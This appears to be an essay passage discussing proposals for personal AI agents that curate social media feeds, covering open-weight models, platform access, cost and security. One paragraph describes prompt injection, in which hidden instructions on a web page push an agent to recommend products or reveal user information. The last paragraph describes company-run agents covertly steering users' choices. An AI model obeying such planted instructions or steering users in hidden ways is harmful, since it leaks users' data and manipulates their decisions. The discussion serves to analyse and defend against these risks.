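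I think this objection is strong against any claim that agents make recommendation transparent, but weaker against the proposal itself. If the agent uses an open-weight model, the user can keep the same version for years, so a setting won't change its meaning because someone else retrained the model. They can also give two models the same posts and instructions and compare the lists. This doesn't explain the models' parameters, but it lets them run tests that a platform's users can't. These benefits are much smaller if the agent uses a company's hosted model, because the company can change the model at any time.

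Agents also depend on what platforms let them access. Lazar and colleagues think an agent could browse pages even where a platform restricts its data feeds, but platforms have strong reasons to resist this. The agent also lacks the platform's data on how other people reacted, which is sometimes the best evidence available. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) treats this as a question of when the agent should overrule the platform. Its agent has the user's history from other services and must decide whether that history justifies changing a ranking based on many people's behaviour.

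Reading everything is also expensive. If an agent read all 1,700 candidates that X considers for one page, at 50 words each, it would process 85,000 words every time the user refreshed the feed. Lazar and colleagues suggest that a small model could make a shortlist first, and they expect costs to keep falling. But a shortlist brings back an old problem, because the larger model never receives what the small one discards.

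Lazar and colleagues have less of an answer to the problem of how much effort agents require from users. They say only that good design must balance user instructions with effortless browsing. They take security more seriously. A web page can contain hidden instructions for the agent to recommend a product or reveal information about its user. No current system is immune to this, and an agent with a detailed description of someone's values would be a valuable target. They consider the danger serious but not clearly worse than the present situation.

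Perhaps the largest risk is that the agents will come from the companies people wanted to escape. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that an agent can seem to be under the user's control while someone else decides which sources it consults. They argue that users must at least be able to see those sources, limit what the agent tells each one, and override the agent's rules. For instance, an agent looking for a quiet vegetarian restaurant could ask a booking service only about free tables and a local friend only about the atmosphere. A travel company's agent that met none of these conditions could give a convincing reason for every hotel it suggested, and the user would never learn which hotels it had ignored.
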